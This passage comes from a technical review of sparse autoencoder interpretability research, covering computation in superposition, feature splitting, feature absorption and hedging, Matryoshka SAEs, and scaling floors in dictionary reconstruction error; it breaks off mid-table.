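ANDs are a narrow class of computations. Bushnaq and Mendel (2024), in *Circuits in Superposition*, extended the approach to arbitrary small neural networks, packing many of them into one large network and assuming that only a few are active on any input. Several neurons in the large network together represent each neuron of a small network, and each of them also helps represent neurons of other small networks. Averaging over the neurons that represent a given small-network neuron recovers its value.

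Some of the mathematics was wrong, because the noise grew too much from layer to layer. *Circuits in Superposition 2* (2025) corrects it with a different arrangement. If the small networks have width d, the large one has width D, and k small networks are active at once, the number that fit is at most about

T = D²/(k²d²),

ignoring logarithms. Doubling the width of the large network makes room for about four times as many small ones, in line with its number of weights.

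The noise arises because the weights of inactive small networks are still present in the large network. In the first layer, the active networks leak a little signal into the inactive ones. In the second layer, the inactive networks' weights act on that signal, and some of the result flows back into the active networks. The construction controls this noise by having each ReLU output zero when it receives only a small false signal. This works only if each small network uses a small fraction of the large network's neurons, because any neuron that lets a signal through also lets noise through.

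This arrangement would leave most neurons inactive, but about 20 per cent of the MLP neurons in GPT-2 are active at a time. *Circuits in Superposition 2* offers a possible explanation. The combination ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) stays constant when x is above 1, even though both neurons are active, so a network could suppress noise without turning its neurons off.

*Rotations in Superposition* (2025) describes a test with hand-written weights, in which one large network runs many small networks that rotate points in a plane. The author reports in a comment that the framework worked when T(d/D)² was below 0.004, which left little room for superposition in networks small enough to run on a laptop. Here T is the number of small networks, d is the width of each, and D is the width of the large network. If the small networks don't share neurons, D/d of them fit. If they do, the reported threshold allows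 0.004(D/d)², which is more only when the large network is over 250 times as wide as each small one. At 1,000 times the width, sharing would fit 4,000 small networks instead of 1,000.

### What kind of wide network fits

A similar count shows a limit on the wider network in the 2022 picture. A layer that connects 1,000 neurons to 1,000 others has a million weights. A version ten times wider connects 10,000 neurons to 10,000 others, which allows 100 million possible connections. The narrow layer has only a hundredth as many weights, so it cannot set all of these connections independently.

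As a rough estimate, suppose each weight in the narrow layer holds 8 bits. That gives 8 million bits in total, or 800 for each neuron of the wide layer. Each connection requires about 9 bits to identify the input neuron and 8 bits to specify the connection's strength. Each wide neuron can therefore have fewer than 50 freely chosen connections, out of a possible 10,000. It can have more only if the connections follow some pattern, as they do when a network computes every pair.

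The limit becomes severe at the thousandfold width that Elhage and colleagues thought a dictionary might need. The wide layer here would then have a million neurons, and the narrow layer would have 8 bits for each of them, but identifying one input among a million takes 20 bits. The narrow layer could store the million features, but it could not compute most of them by separate, arbitrary rules. Either other layers would have to do some of the computation, or the rules would need a common structure.

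The counting argument rules out the fifth claim for wide networks in general, but the claim could still hold for sparsely connected or highly structured ones. The 2022 picture already required few neurons to be active at once, and the counting argument adds a restriction on their connections. The constructions meet this restriction because each logic gate has only two inputs and the packed networks are not connected to one another.

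However, the packing result doesn't support the literal reading over its rivals. Bushnaq and Mendel observe that the small networks need not represent anything internally as sparse features or single directions. They also suggest that the large network's weights might split into a sum of parts, one for each small network, which is the idea behind parameter decomposition.

### Do trained toy models compute in superposition?

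The constructions prove that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. The absolute-value experiment of 2022 was an early sign that training can find them. In 2025, Braun and colleagues used a related task as a test case for parameter decomposition, training a network with 50 neurons to output the ReLU of each of 100 sparse features. Its loss was lower than if it had handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest, so it seemed to be computing 100 functions with 50 neurons.

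Bhagat and colleagues (2025), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found another source for the advantage. The network received its features along fixed random directions that overlapped slightly, and a residual connection carried this mixed signal straight to the output. This was equivalent to training the neurons to output ReLU(x) + Mx, where the matrix M describes the mixing. The network lowered its loss by correcting for the mixing, without computing any extra ReLUs. When Bhagat and colleagues set M to zero, the advantage vanished, even if they continued training a network that had first been trained with mixing. Shi and colleagues caution that the results come from single training runs and that the full mechanism remains unknown.

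Shi and colleagues also describe a 2026 follow-up by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, who removed the residual connection and changed the loss. With squared error, the network handled half the 100 features and ignored the others. With the fourth power of the error, known as an L4 loss, it handled all of them about equally well. The other powers they tried between 2.5 and 8 also spread the error evenly.

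The power used in the loss affects whether sharing neurons is better than ignoring features. In a simplified case with 100 features, suppose that ignoring a feature causes an error of 1, and that sharing neurons causes an error of e on every feature. Ignoring half of the features gives a total loss of 50 whether errors are squared or raised to the fourth power. Sharing gives a loss of 100e² under squared error, which is lower than 50 only if e is below 0.71. Under the fourth power, the loss is 100e⁴, which is lower than 50 if e is below 0.84. The threshold rises because higher powers penalise a few large errors more than many moderate ones.

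In the L4 network, each feature had a codeword, a set of 5 to 7 of the 50 neurons, and each neuron belonged to the codewords of 10 to 12 features. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved one feature's pattern of activity onto another's codeword neurons, the second feature became the strongest output in every pair they tested. They then rebuilt the weights from the codewords and three numbers: one value for weights inside a codeword, one for weights outside it, and a scale for the decoder. The rebuilt network's loss was 1.13 times the trained network's, while the losses of three simpler baselines were 26 to 56 times as high.

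This is good evidence that training can produce computation in superposition, because the explanation accounts for nearly all of the network's performance and direct intervention supports it. The codewords also resemble the random subsets in the construction by Hänni and colleagues. But the outputs rose on average only about 0.81 for each unit they should have risen, and each function again involved only one feature.

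The network also had only one layer of computation, so it had none of the noise that appears from the second layer on. *Circuits in Superposition 2* reports preliminary experiments in which one-layer networks trained with squared error connected each circuit to a small set of neurons only when the researcher added noise to their inputs. *Compressed Computation* (Newgas, 2025) likewise reports dense circuits in a toy model of the all-pairs AND problem, which needs only one layer. For combinations of features, the best trained example may be a 2025 study by Adler and colleagues. They trained two-layer networks on formulas made of ANDs and found signs of the routing that Adler and Shavit had designed by hand.

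### From toy models to language models

Researchers haven't shown anything comparable in a language model. They don't know which functions the model is supposed to compute, so they can't compare the number of functions with the number of neurons, as they can in a toy model. Language models are also trained with cross-entropy loss, and the experiments with squared error and L4 loss don't show which solution cross-entropy would favour.

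Hänni and colleagues prove that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights makes all pairwise ANDs readable, so a probe could find an AND that the model never learned and does not use. Finding many readable ANDs in a model therefore would not settle the question. Researchers would also have to test whether those ANDs affect the model's later computation.

The constructions also need structure that language may not have. Bushnaq and Mendel say they do not know whether real data are sparse in a way that would lead training to form rarely active circuits. They also ignore correlations between circuits, which could change the best way to arrange them. *Circuits in Superposition 2* tentatively predicts that each circuit in a real network uses only a small subset of the neurons. Researchers could test this once they can reliably identify whole circuits.

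## Does the list of features settle as dictionaries grow?

If a model has a definite list of features, as the first claim of the 2022 picture holds, the latents should stop changing once dictionaries are wide enough. So far they have kept changing. One latent in a narrow dictionary often becomes several more specific latents in a wider one, a pattern researchers call feature splitting.

### From one base64 latent to many

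With 512 latents, Bricken and colleagues found a single latent for base64, an encoding made of letters, digits and a few symbols. It seemed to be active on every base64 token. With 4,096 latents, they found three that covered roughly the same tokens. One responded mainly to letters and another mainly to digits. The researchers couldn't make sense of the third until they noticed that it responded to a token that decodes to six spaces. The examples that activated it most strongly contained base64 that decodes to ordinary ASCII text, while those for the other two did not. With 16,384 latents, there were many more for base64.

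The latents also differed in their effects. The digit latent made other base64 tokens much more likely than it did digits. Bricken and colleagues attribute this to the model's tokenizer. It would have merged two neighbouring digits into one token, so a single-digit token is normally followed by something other than a digit. Distinguishing digits from letters therefore helps the model predict text.

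Bricken and colleagues conjecture that there is an idealised set of features, which dictionary learning would return if the dictionary's width were unlimited. Many of these features form clusters with very similar directions because they lead to similar outputs. For example, features for full stops in different contexts would all predict a space and a capital letter. A dictionary with too few latents covers each cluster with one broad latent, and a wider dictionary can separate the cluster into its individual features.

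If this is right, choosing the correct number of latents matters less than it seems, because a narrow dictionary usefully summarizes the full list. The conjecture also explains some odd latents in narrow dictionaries, such as one that responds to every word whose first token is "P". This latent is odd because simple statistics about which token follows which would do the same job, with little need for the MLP layer. In wider dictionaries, it splits into many latents that respond to "P" in particular contexts and have different effects.

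However, a wider dictionary does more than subdivide the latents of a narrower one. Bricken and colleagues traced latents for mathematics and physics across three dictionary widths and found that some split while others merged, so the latents did not form a tree.

The base64 case also has a simpler interpretation. The model might have one feature for base64 and another for digits, and combine them. A wide dictionary could still give the combination its own latent, just as a dictionary for coloured shapes can have a latent for "blue square". The base64-digit latent would then describe the model's behaviour correctly without being one of the model's features.

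### How rare a concept can be

The three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet contain both split latents and new ones. Templeton and colleagues found one latent for San Francisco in the narrowest dictionary, two in the middle one and eleven in the widest. The two wider dictionaries also had a group of latents about earthquakes, and none of the nearest latents in the narrowest dictionary seemed related to them.

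To test how complete the dictionaries were, Templeton and colleagues gave the model short phrases that named a concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman". They took the five most active latents on the last token, had Claude 3 Sonnet describe what each responded to, and asked a person whether any description singled out the concept. In the widest dictionary, they found latents for only about 60 per cent of the London boroughs, though the model can list all of them and name dozens of streets in many. Templeton and colleagues take this as a sign that the model has many more features than they found.

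The test assumes that if a model has learned about a borough, it has a feature for it. Templeton and colleagues point out that it might not need one, since latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. The missing 40 per cent could therefore include boroughs that the model represents only as combinations of other features.

Whether a concept had a latent depended heavily on how often it occurred. Templeton and colleagues checked between 100 and 200 concepts in each of four categories, which were chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. In all three dictionaries, a concept had an even chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. For the widest dictionary, with about 12 million live latents, that frequency is a little less than once in 12 million tokens.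 By the same rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live latents to have the same chance.

Training such a dictionary would take a great deal of computation. If a latent needs a fixed number of examples to form, the training data must grow in proportion to the number of latents. Computation grows with the product of the two, and therefore with the square of the number of latents. A billion live latents is about 85 times as many as the widest dictionary had, so training would take roughly 7,000 times as much computation, assuming the same share of dead latents.

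The frequencies come from searching text similar to the dictionaries' training data, which was itself similar to the model's. So Templeton and colleagues can't tell whether rare concepts lack latents because they appeared too rarely in the dictionaries' training data or in the model's.

### Three explanations

Three explanations of splitting make different predictions about what wider dictionaries will find.

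| Explanation | Latents for one topic as width grows | What separates the narrow latents |
|---|---|---|
| The model has a finite list, and narrow dictionaries blur it | The number rises, then stops | Differences between the model's own features |
| The model has hierarchies or continuous families | The number can keep rising | Real differences, but the number of divisions depends on the dictionary |
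| The training objective rewards splitting by itself | The number can rise even if nothing is left to divide | Possibly nothing that the model uses |

The earthquake latents fit a finite list of features well, since a larger dictionary should find features that a smaller one missed. If the list is finite, the number of latents should also level off as dictionaries grow. That would distinguish this explanation from others, but nobody has yet seen it happen for a large model. When Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a small model's weights, the number of live components stayed roughly constant, but their method does not search for sparse codes.

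### Hierarchies and continuous families

Many concepts form hierarchies. Every labrador is a dog, so a feature for labradors would be active only when a feature for dogs is active too. Dorrell proves that a dictionary that exactly minimises the usual objective can't contain such a pair of latents.

Suppose a model represents a labrador as the sum of two perpendicular directions of length one, "dog" and "labrador". A dictionary with a latent for each direction needs a total activation of 2. If we reduce the dog latent's activation on labradors by a small amount ε and tilt the labrador latent towards the dog direction to compensate, the reconstruction stays the same, but the total activation falls to (1 − ε) + √(1 + ε²), or about 2 − ε. The tilt does no harm on other inputs, because the labrador latent is never active without a dog. Training penalises total activation, so it pushes the two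 latents towards never being active together. A wide dictionary can achieve this by replacing the dog latent with a separate latent for each breed. It can also keep the dog latent but make it inactive on labradors, which is called feature absorption.

Real SAEs seem to obey this rule. In an SAE for GPT-2, Dorrell checked about 14 million ordered pairs of latents and found no violations on the kind of text used to train it. There were violations on French and German text and on computer code, so the rule was not trivially true. Therefore, if a wide dictionary lacks a general latent, that is not evidence that the model lacks the general feature. Dorrell also argues that splitting probably doesn't show that networks fail to represent hierarchies.

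In Dorrell's theory, splitting ends once every ray has its own latent, where a ray is a direction in which activations lie from a central point. There may be only a few rays. When Dorrell trained a dictionary with 30 latents on points arranged in a cross, only four latents were ever active, one for each arm. A finite list of features can therefore produce a finite dictionary if the features occur one at a time. If they occur in combinations, the rays are the combinations, which may vastly outnumber the features.

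Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, ask how continuous features, which they call feature manifolds, would affect the rest of the dictionary. They treat training as dividing a fixed number of latents, N, among features of different frequencies. If every feature is either on or off, it is best to give one latent to each of the N most common features. Widening the dictionary then adds rarer features, which matches what Templeton and colleagues saw.

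If some features are manifolds, a larger dictionary may use its extra latents to divide those features more finely instead of finding new ones. Suppose the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i^(1+α), and the loss on a feature with n latents is proportional to 1/n^β. When β is small, the loss falls slowly, so dividing the same feature again always reduces it a little more. Michaud and colleagues show that if α is smaller than β, the number of features found grows in proportion to N, the number of latents. If β is smaller than α, it grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, ten times as many latents would find only about five times as many features. In one simulation, where the most common feature was a manifold and all the others were either on or off, a dictionary with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

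By the same formulas, the frequency test on Claude 3 Sonnet can't distinguish the two cases. The frequency of the rarest feature found falls as 1/N^(1+α) in the first case, where most latents stand for new features, and as 1/N^(1+β) in the second, where most stand for slices of old ones. Templeton and colleagues observed a relation close to 1/N between the frequency of rare concepts and the number of live latents, which fits a very small value of either α or β.

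Michaud and colleagues do not settle which case applies to real dictionaries. When they trained SAEs on points at a fixed distance from the centre of a sphere, the loss on higher-dimensional spheres was still falling at 10,000 latents. When the distance varied, the loss stopped falling at about two latents per dimension. They consider this the best argument that manifolds are harmless in practice, since the distance represents a feature's strength, which varies in real features.

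This seems to conflict with Dorrell's result, because varying the strength of a feature doesn't change the number of rays. The difference probably comes from the encoder. Dorrell's theory allows any activations that lower the loss, whereas an SAE has to compute them with a matrix and a threshold. If a latent's threshold makes it respond within 15 degrees of its direction when the feature has strength 0.5, it will respond within 76 degrees at strength 2. The SAE can't keep a latent's range of directions narrow at every strength, so it gains less from splitting the feature among more latents. Whether splitting stops may therefore depend on the type of encoder as well as on the model.

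### Splitting with nothing to split

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, give an example in which two latents are the right answer but the objective still favours many. Each artificial activation has 100 dimensions. It starts at a point μ or the opposite point −μ with equal probability, both at distance 2 from the origin, plus Gaussian noise with variance 1 in every dimension. The two groups overlap very little, so one would hope to find one latent for each.

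For every strength of the sparsity penalty λ, Makelov and colleagues searched for the best SAE with two latents pointing at μ and −μ. They compared it with a dictionary of 1,000 latents with directions drawn at random from the same distribution as the data, adjusting only the scale of its encoder. The random dictionary had the lower total loss at every λ they compared, up to the point where the two correct latents were almost never active. They estimated the losses for unlimited data, so overfitting to a small sample can't be the reason. When they trained SAEs with many latents on this data, many of those latents also stayed active.

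The noise explains the result. The average squared length of an activation is 104, with 4 from μ and 100 from the noise. Both correct latents lie on a single line, so even without a sparsity penalty they leave an error of 99 from the other dimensions. Random latents can rebuild some of that noise. If the activation's component along a latent's direction is q, that latent can lower the loss by (q − λ/2)² when q is greater than λ/2. For the correct latent, q averages 2. For a random direction, q is typically about 1 in size, but the largest q among 1,000 random directions is usually above 3. With λ = 3, a rough calculation shows that the correct latent lowers the loss by about 1 on average, and the best-placed random latent by about 3.

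Most of the activation in this example is unstructured noise, which makes the case for splitting unusually strong. But Makelov and colleagues saw similar splitting in GPT-2 Small, on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". One of the model's attention heads carries information about which of the two names came first. That information has only two possible values, yet SAEs trained on such sentences repeatedly divided it among ten or more latents. Each latent was active on a small, mostly separate group of sentences, and the groups had no clear meaning. These latents were more similar than expected by chance across SAEs trained from different random starts or on different sentences, so overfitting probably isn't the whole explanation.

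The divisions between the base64 latents, by contrast, had a meaning and matched differences in the model's predictions. The training objective alone explains why a dictionary might divide base64 further, but not why it divided it into letters, digits and encoded text.

### The size of the wider network

Feature splitting is evidence against treating any one dictionary's latents as the neurons of the wider network. A latent that looks like a single feature at one width may be a blend of several at another, and a latent that responds to a narrow range of inputs may be a combination of features or a slice of a continuous one. The number of live latents is also a poor estimate of how many neurons the wider network has. It can be too low because the dictionary misses rare features, or too high because it divides common ones.

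Splitting does not refute the first claim. A model with a finite list of on-or-off features would still produce splitting while the dictionary was too narrow, and would continue to afterwards if the features occurred in combinations. A dictionary that stopped growing would not prove the claim either, since the SAEs trained on spheres of varying strength settled on a few latents for a continuous feature.

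Larger dictionaries alone are therefore unlikely to settle the question. A more direct test is whether the narrow latents have distinct effects on the model's later layers. If the effect of the base64 digit latent were just the sum of a general base64 effect and a general digit effect, there would be little reason to count it as a separate feature. An effect that the two broader features couldn't explain would be better evidence that the larger sparse network has a neuron for it.

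## Does a search for sparse codes find the model's own features?

The third claim of the 2022 picture is that only a few features are active on any input, and that a search for sparse codes will therefore find them. Feature absorption is a direct test of this claim. It occurs when a general latent fails to activate on certain inputs because a more specific latent has taken over its role there. This can happen even when the model has exactly the kind of features the picture describes and the dictionary has one latent for each.

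### How a dictionary absorbs a feature

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) named the effect and proved that it lowers the training loss. Suppose a model has one feature for words that start with S and another for the word "short", so the second is never active without the first. Their directions w₁ and w₂ are perpendicular unit vectors, and each feature has the value 1 when active. The activation h is then w₁ for most S words and w₁ + w₂ for "short".

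The dictionary we would hope to find has one latent per direction, but another dictionary reconstructs the activations equally well. Its latent 2 has the direction w₁ + w₂, so it can reconstruct the activation for "short" by itself. Its latent 1 still has the direction w₁, but its value is (w₁ − w₂)·h instead of w₁·h, so the latent is 1 on other S words and 0 on "short".

Now suppose that feature 1 occurs alone on 20 per cent of inputs and both features occur on 10 per cent.

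| Input | Frequency | Latents 1 and 2 without absorption | Latents 1 and 2 with absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 alone | 20% | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Both features | 10% | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
| Neither | 70% | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Average total activation | | 0.4 | 0.3 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation perfectly, but absorption lowers the average sparsity penalty from 0.4λ to 0.3λ. As with the dog and labrador latents, each step towards absorption lowers the loss, so training favours complete absorption. The gain is smaller if all decoder directions must have length one, as in the SAEs of Bricken and colleagues. Latent 2 then needs an activation of √2 to reconstruct "short", and the average penalty falls only to about 0.34λ (this calculation is not from the paper).

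None of this requires superposition, since the two directions are perpendicular and so don't interfere. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this by training an SAE with four latents on four features with perpendicular directions in 50 dimensions. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature occurred only together with another, more general one, the SAE absorbed the general feature into the specific feature's latent but still recovered the two unrelated features.

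Absorption was only partial in less tidy versions of the example. When the general feature varied in strength, its latent was still active alongside the specific one, but at about 0.2 instead of 1. When the specific feature occurred without the general one 5 per cent of the time, the general latent fell only to 0.67. Absorption also appeared in an SAE with a cap on the number of active latents instead of a sparsity penalty. Under a cap, absorption allows another latent to be active, which can improve the reconstruction.

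### First letters in Gemma 2 2B

To find absorption in a language model, researchers need to know when a latent should be active. Chanin and colleagues chose first letters, because anyone can check whether a word starts with S. They studied Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, using SAEs published by Google DeepMind, with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents. Each prompt listed words with their first letters, then gave a new word, and the model had to supply its first letter.

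For each letter, they trained a linear probe to detect, from the activation at a word, whether the word starts with that letter, and then looked for the SAE latent most similar to the probe. No SAE's latents classified first letters as well as the probes did.

One SAE in an early layer had a latent that seemed to stand for "starts with S". Its F1 score, which combines how often the latent is right when active with the share of S words it activates on, was 0.81 out of 1. But it did not activate on "short", although the probe classified that word correctly and the model could spell it. A latent that responded to variants of "short" activated instead. Its direction was only about a fifth as similar to the probe as the main latent's, but it activated about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

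Chanin and colleagues then set each latent to zero in turn and measured how much the model's preference for the correct letter fell. The "short" latent had by far the largest effect. After they removed the probe's direction from this latent, setting it to zero no longer had a significant effect. So the model was using the "starts with S" direction on "short", and the SAE had stored that direction in a latent that appeared to mean something else.

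They measured absorption as the share of words that the probe classified correctly but for which the letter latents were inactive and a single other latent had taken over their role. Absorption occurred in every SAE they tested, including some they trained on two other small models, and the rates were higher in wider and sparser SAEs. In very sparse SAEs, the letter latents were usually right when active but missed many words, while in less sparse SAEs they caught more words but were also active on wrong ones.

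The measure probably underestimates absorption. It misses cases where the main latent is weakly active and cases where several latents share its role. It also cannot be applied after layer 17, because by then the model has moved information about the letter to the position where it will answer, so changing the activation at the word has little effect. On the other hand, spelling may be unusually prone to absorption, because a word always has the same first letter and every latent for a single word therefore forms a perfect hierarchy with a letter latent.

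Absorption does occur outside spelling. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on a small language model of children's stories. In the SAE with 300 latents, one responded to "she", "girl" and female names, including "Lily". In the SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent did not respond to "Lily", which had its own latent.

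### Too few latents, or too few active ones

Wider dictionaries absorb more, but narrower ones make a different error, which *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) calls hedging. A latent that should represent one feature also includes part of a correlated feature that has no latent of its own.

The "short" example shows why. Suppose the dictionary has only one latent. If it points along w₁, it misses w₂ on 10 per cent of inputs, so the average squared error is 0.1. If it tilts 22.5 degrees towards w₂, the error falls to about 0.059, the lowest possible with one direction (again, this calculation is not from the paper). Minimising the reconstruction error causes this tilt, and a stronger sparsity penalty does not prevent it, because the latent is active on the same inputs either way. Dorrell proves a similar result for optimal dictionaries in general. A dictionary with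 a latent for dogs but none for labradors has to mix some of the labrador direction into the dog latent, even if the two directions are perpendicular.

Hedging doesn't require a hierarchy. If two features tend to occur together, the latent for one includes some of the other, though a strong enough penalty can prevent this. If they occur together less often than chance, the latent includes a negative amount of the other, and the penalty doesn't prevent it. For example, a latent for French poetry might include a small negative component of a Harry Potter feature.

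To measure hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to trained SAEs and continued training. If an old latent had been hedging, its direction should lose the part that a new latent now represents. In one case, they added a single latent, which came to represent style sheets in web pages. The old latent that changed most represented an HTML attribute used mainly to link to style sheets. Hedging fell steeply as dictionaries grew from 128 to 65,536 latents, but every SAE showed some. They did not test larger dictionaries, but even the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet seemed to lack many features, so hedging probably affects it too.

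A dictionary can also have enough latents but allow too few of them to be active at once. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) generated data from 50 correlated features with perpendicular directions. On average, 11 features were active at once. An SAE with an average of 11 active latents learned the features exactly. An SAE with 18 still learned many of them, but in an SAE with 5, every latent was a mixture of features.

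Training leads to these mixtures because they lower the reconstruction error. With 5 active latents, the trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, while a dictionary with the 50 correct directions had an error of 4.88. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that when too few latents are active, the correct dictionary is not a local optimum, so training would move away from it. This undermines the common practice of comparing SAEs by how well they reconstruct at a given sparsity, since in this example the correct dictionary would rank below the trained SAE.

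They suggest choosing the number of active latents that minimizes the average overlap between decoder directions. In the toy model this gave the right number, and in Gemma 2 2B it matched the number at which sparse probes, which detect a property from a few latents, did best. They conclude that most commonly used SAEs have too few active latents. However, the right number may differ between features. In the first-letter experiments, rare letters such as Z did best in the sparsest SAEs, and other letters did best in less sparse ones.

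### Nested dictionaries and their price

The Matryoshka SAE of Bussmann and colleagues is the best-known fix for absorption. It puts the latents in a fixed order and reconstructs each activation several times, first from a small group of latents, then from larger groups that contain the smaller ones. The training loss is the sum of the errors of these reconstructions.

Suppose the smallest group contains only the "starts with S" latent. If this latent is inactive on "short", the group reconstructs nothing on that word, and its average squared error is 0.2. If the latent stays active, the error is 0.1. Absorption still reduces the sparsity penalty, but the extra error outweighs this reduction unless the penalty is strong.

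On artificial data with a known hierarchy, a Matryoshka SAE recovered both the general and specific features, while a standard SAE absorbed the general ones. On Gemma 2 2B, Matryoshka SAEs had much lower absorption rates than standard ones, but their reconstruction was slightly worse and they took somewhat longer to train. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites similar results from SAEBench, a standard set of tests for SAEs, where Matryoshka SAEs also showed less splitting.

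But the smallest group is a narrow dictionary, so it hedges. In the example, the single latent lowers its error by tilting towards "short". *HiPACE* (2026) analyses Matryoshka training on an artificial hierarchy. It has to assume that the first latent lines up with the general feature, because the average activation also contains the specific features.

Chanin and colleagues tried to balance hedging against absorption. Hedging adds some of the specific feature to what the general latent reads, and absorption subtracts some, so the two can cancel if the inner group has the right weight. In a toy model with one general and three specific features, a weight of 0.25 gave a nearly perfect dictionary. On Gemma 2 2B, they used five nested groups and gave each group three quarters of the weight of the next larger one. The resulting SAE did better than both standard and ordinary Matryoshka SAEs on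 several tests. But no single set of weights suits every feature, so some hedging and absorption remain.

Matryoshka SAEs also impose a hierarchy in advance. The researcher chooses the sizes of the groups, or a rule for drawing them at random, and training fills the first group with the few latents that together reduce the error most. The dictionary will tend to run from general to specific whether or not the model organises its features that way, so the order of its latents is poor evidence of a hierarchy in the model.

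### When recovery is possible

Theorists have worked out some conditions under which an SAE recovers known features. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, assume independent features that are all equally rare. As each feature's chance of being active approaches zero, a dictionary with the correct directions becomes optimal and its latents return the correct values. This happens because almost every input with any active features has only one, so features rarely interfere with each other.

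At ordinary levels of sparsity, the latents can have the wrong values even if their directions are right. Cui and colleagues give an example with three features whose values are 0.5, 1 and 0.8. The first has a dimension to itself, and the other two share a dimension in opposite directions. The latents have values of 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so the weakest feature appears to be the strongest.

Their theorem also requires that no two feature directions have a positive dot product. In a space of m dimensions, at most 2m directions can meet this condition, so a layer with 4,000 dimensions could hold at most 8,000 features. That is far fewer than the millions of latents in the dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet. The theorem therefore does not cover the heavy superposition that motivated those dictionaries.

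In *On the Theoretical Foundation of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) extend the analysis to transcoders and other relatives of the SAE. They find that when features are extremely rare, a dictionary is close to optimal exactly when it reconstructs each feature correctly on its own. A dictionary can meet this condition without finding the features. For example, a ReLU dictionary with two latents per dimension, one for positive values and one for negative, reconstructs every activation perfectly, whatever the features are. The pressure towards sparsity has to rule out such dictionaries, but it also causes absorption.

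Training may also fail to reach the optimum. Tang and colleagues describe a dictionary with two latents, only one of which can be active at a time. If the first latent responds more strongly to both features, the second is never active, and gradient descent cannot correct this. They also call this absorption, but here one latent merges two features, whereas in the "short" example each feature still has a latent. Their analysis helps explain why resetting dead latents during training is useful.

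Dorrell asks which features an optimal dictionary can contain, without assuming that the features are independent or extremely rare. A set of features can appear in an optimal dictionary if, whenever one feature is inactive, the others can still take their full range of values. Independent sparse features meet this condition. An optimal dictionary can also contain mutually exclusive categories such as "mammal" and "fish", but not hierarchies. The dictionary splits a quantity that is active more than half the time into two latents with opposite directions. Sun and colleagues had found such pairs in SAEs for Gemma 2, and the pairs disappeared when they allowed latents to be negative.

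### What it means to blame the method

A defender of the literal reading can reply that these are faults of SAEs, not evidence against the picture. This is clearly right in the toy models, where the features exist and each has its own direction, but the SAE still gets them wrong. The experiments on Gemma 2 2B also give the picture some support. The single direction that the probe had learned from many words also encoded the first letter of "short", although the SAE had obscured it, as we would expect if the model had a feature for words that start with S.

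But accepting this reply means giving up the second half of the third claim. Features may well be sparse, yet the sparsest description of the activations need not use the model's own directions. So a lower training loss isn't evidence that a dictionary has come closer to the wider network, and better optimisation could move it further away.

The reply also weakens the evidence from SAEs for the picture. If the training objective can reshape features this much, an interpretable latent is only a rough guide to what the model represents. Dorrell considers it unclear whether networks use sparse linear features in superposition, and argues that finding out requires tools that can separate what an SAE imposes from what is in the network.

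The repairs do not remove this difficulty, because they depend on information that the search was supposed to provide. Using Matryoshka SAEs requires a guess about how features nest, and choosing the number of active latents requires a guess about how many features are active at once. Researchers can check these guesses in a toy model, where the features are known.

Absorption also makes the safety argument of Elhage and colleagues harder to carry out. A latent that seemed to represent deception might not activate on one kind of deception that had its own latent. Researchers could search the other latents for the missing part of the direction, as Chanin and colleagues did for "short". But that search relied on a probe trained on labelled examples, so it works only for properties someone has already thought to look for.

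## Is what the dictionaries leave out only noise?

Absorption can occur even when a dictionary reconstructs every activation perfectly, but no dictionary for a language model does so. Researchers usually report the average squared length of the reconstruction error, h − ĥ, as a fraction of the variance of the activations. This fraction is 0 for a perfect dictionary and 1 for one that always returns the average activation.

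Under the fourth claim of the 2022 picture, this error can contain only missing features and structureless noise. Suppose the features are equally strong and nearly perpendicular, and the i-th most common one occurs with a frequency proportional to 1/i^(1+α). If a dictionary holds the N most common features, the variance of the missing ones falls roughly as 1/N^α (this calculation is not from a paper). As dictionaries widen, the error should therefore follow a power law down to a floor set by the noise, and the error left at that floor should have no structure.

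### A floor in the scaling curves

In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) measured how the error of SAEs trained on GPT-2 small and GPT-4 changes with the SAEs' width. These SAEs cap the number of active latents at k instead of using a sparsity penalty. A power law fitted the errors much better when they added a constant. For GPT-4, their published coefficients give a constant of about 20 per cent of the variance with 32 active latents and 18 per cent with 128.

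The constant term in the error is surprising, because an arbitrarily wide dictionary can reconstruct every activation perfectly. "Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" suggests that activations mix components with different amounts of structure, and that dictionaries improve most slowly on the least structured ones. As a control, the paper reports SAEs trained on Gaussian noise with 768 dimensions, the same number as GPT-2 small's residual stream. Their error fell as the width to the power −0.04, compared with about −0.26 for GPT-2 small's activations. At these rates, halving the error takes a dictionary about 14 times as wide for the activations and about 34 million times as wide for the noise. Noise in the activations would therefore look like a constant error at any width researchers could test.

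Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found a similar curve for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, using published SAEs with about 60 active latents. Shi and colleagues give the fitted fraction of unexplained variance at width N as

0.186 + 2.708/N^0.317.

The table shows what this formula implies.

| Dictionary width | Unexplained variance | Share of it due to the constant |
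|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 31% | 60% |
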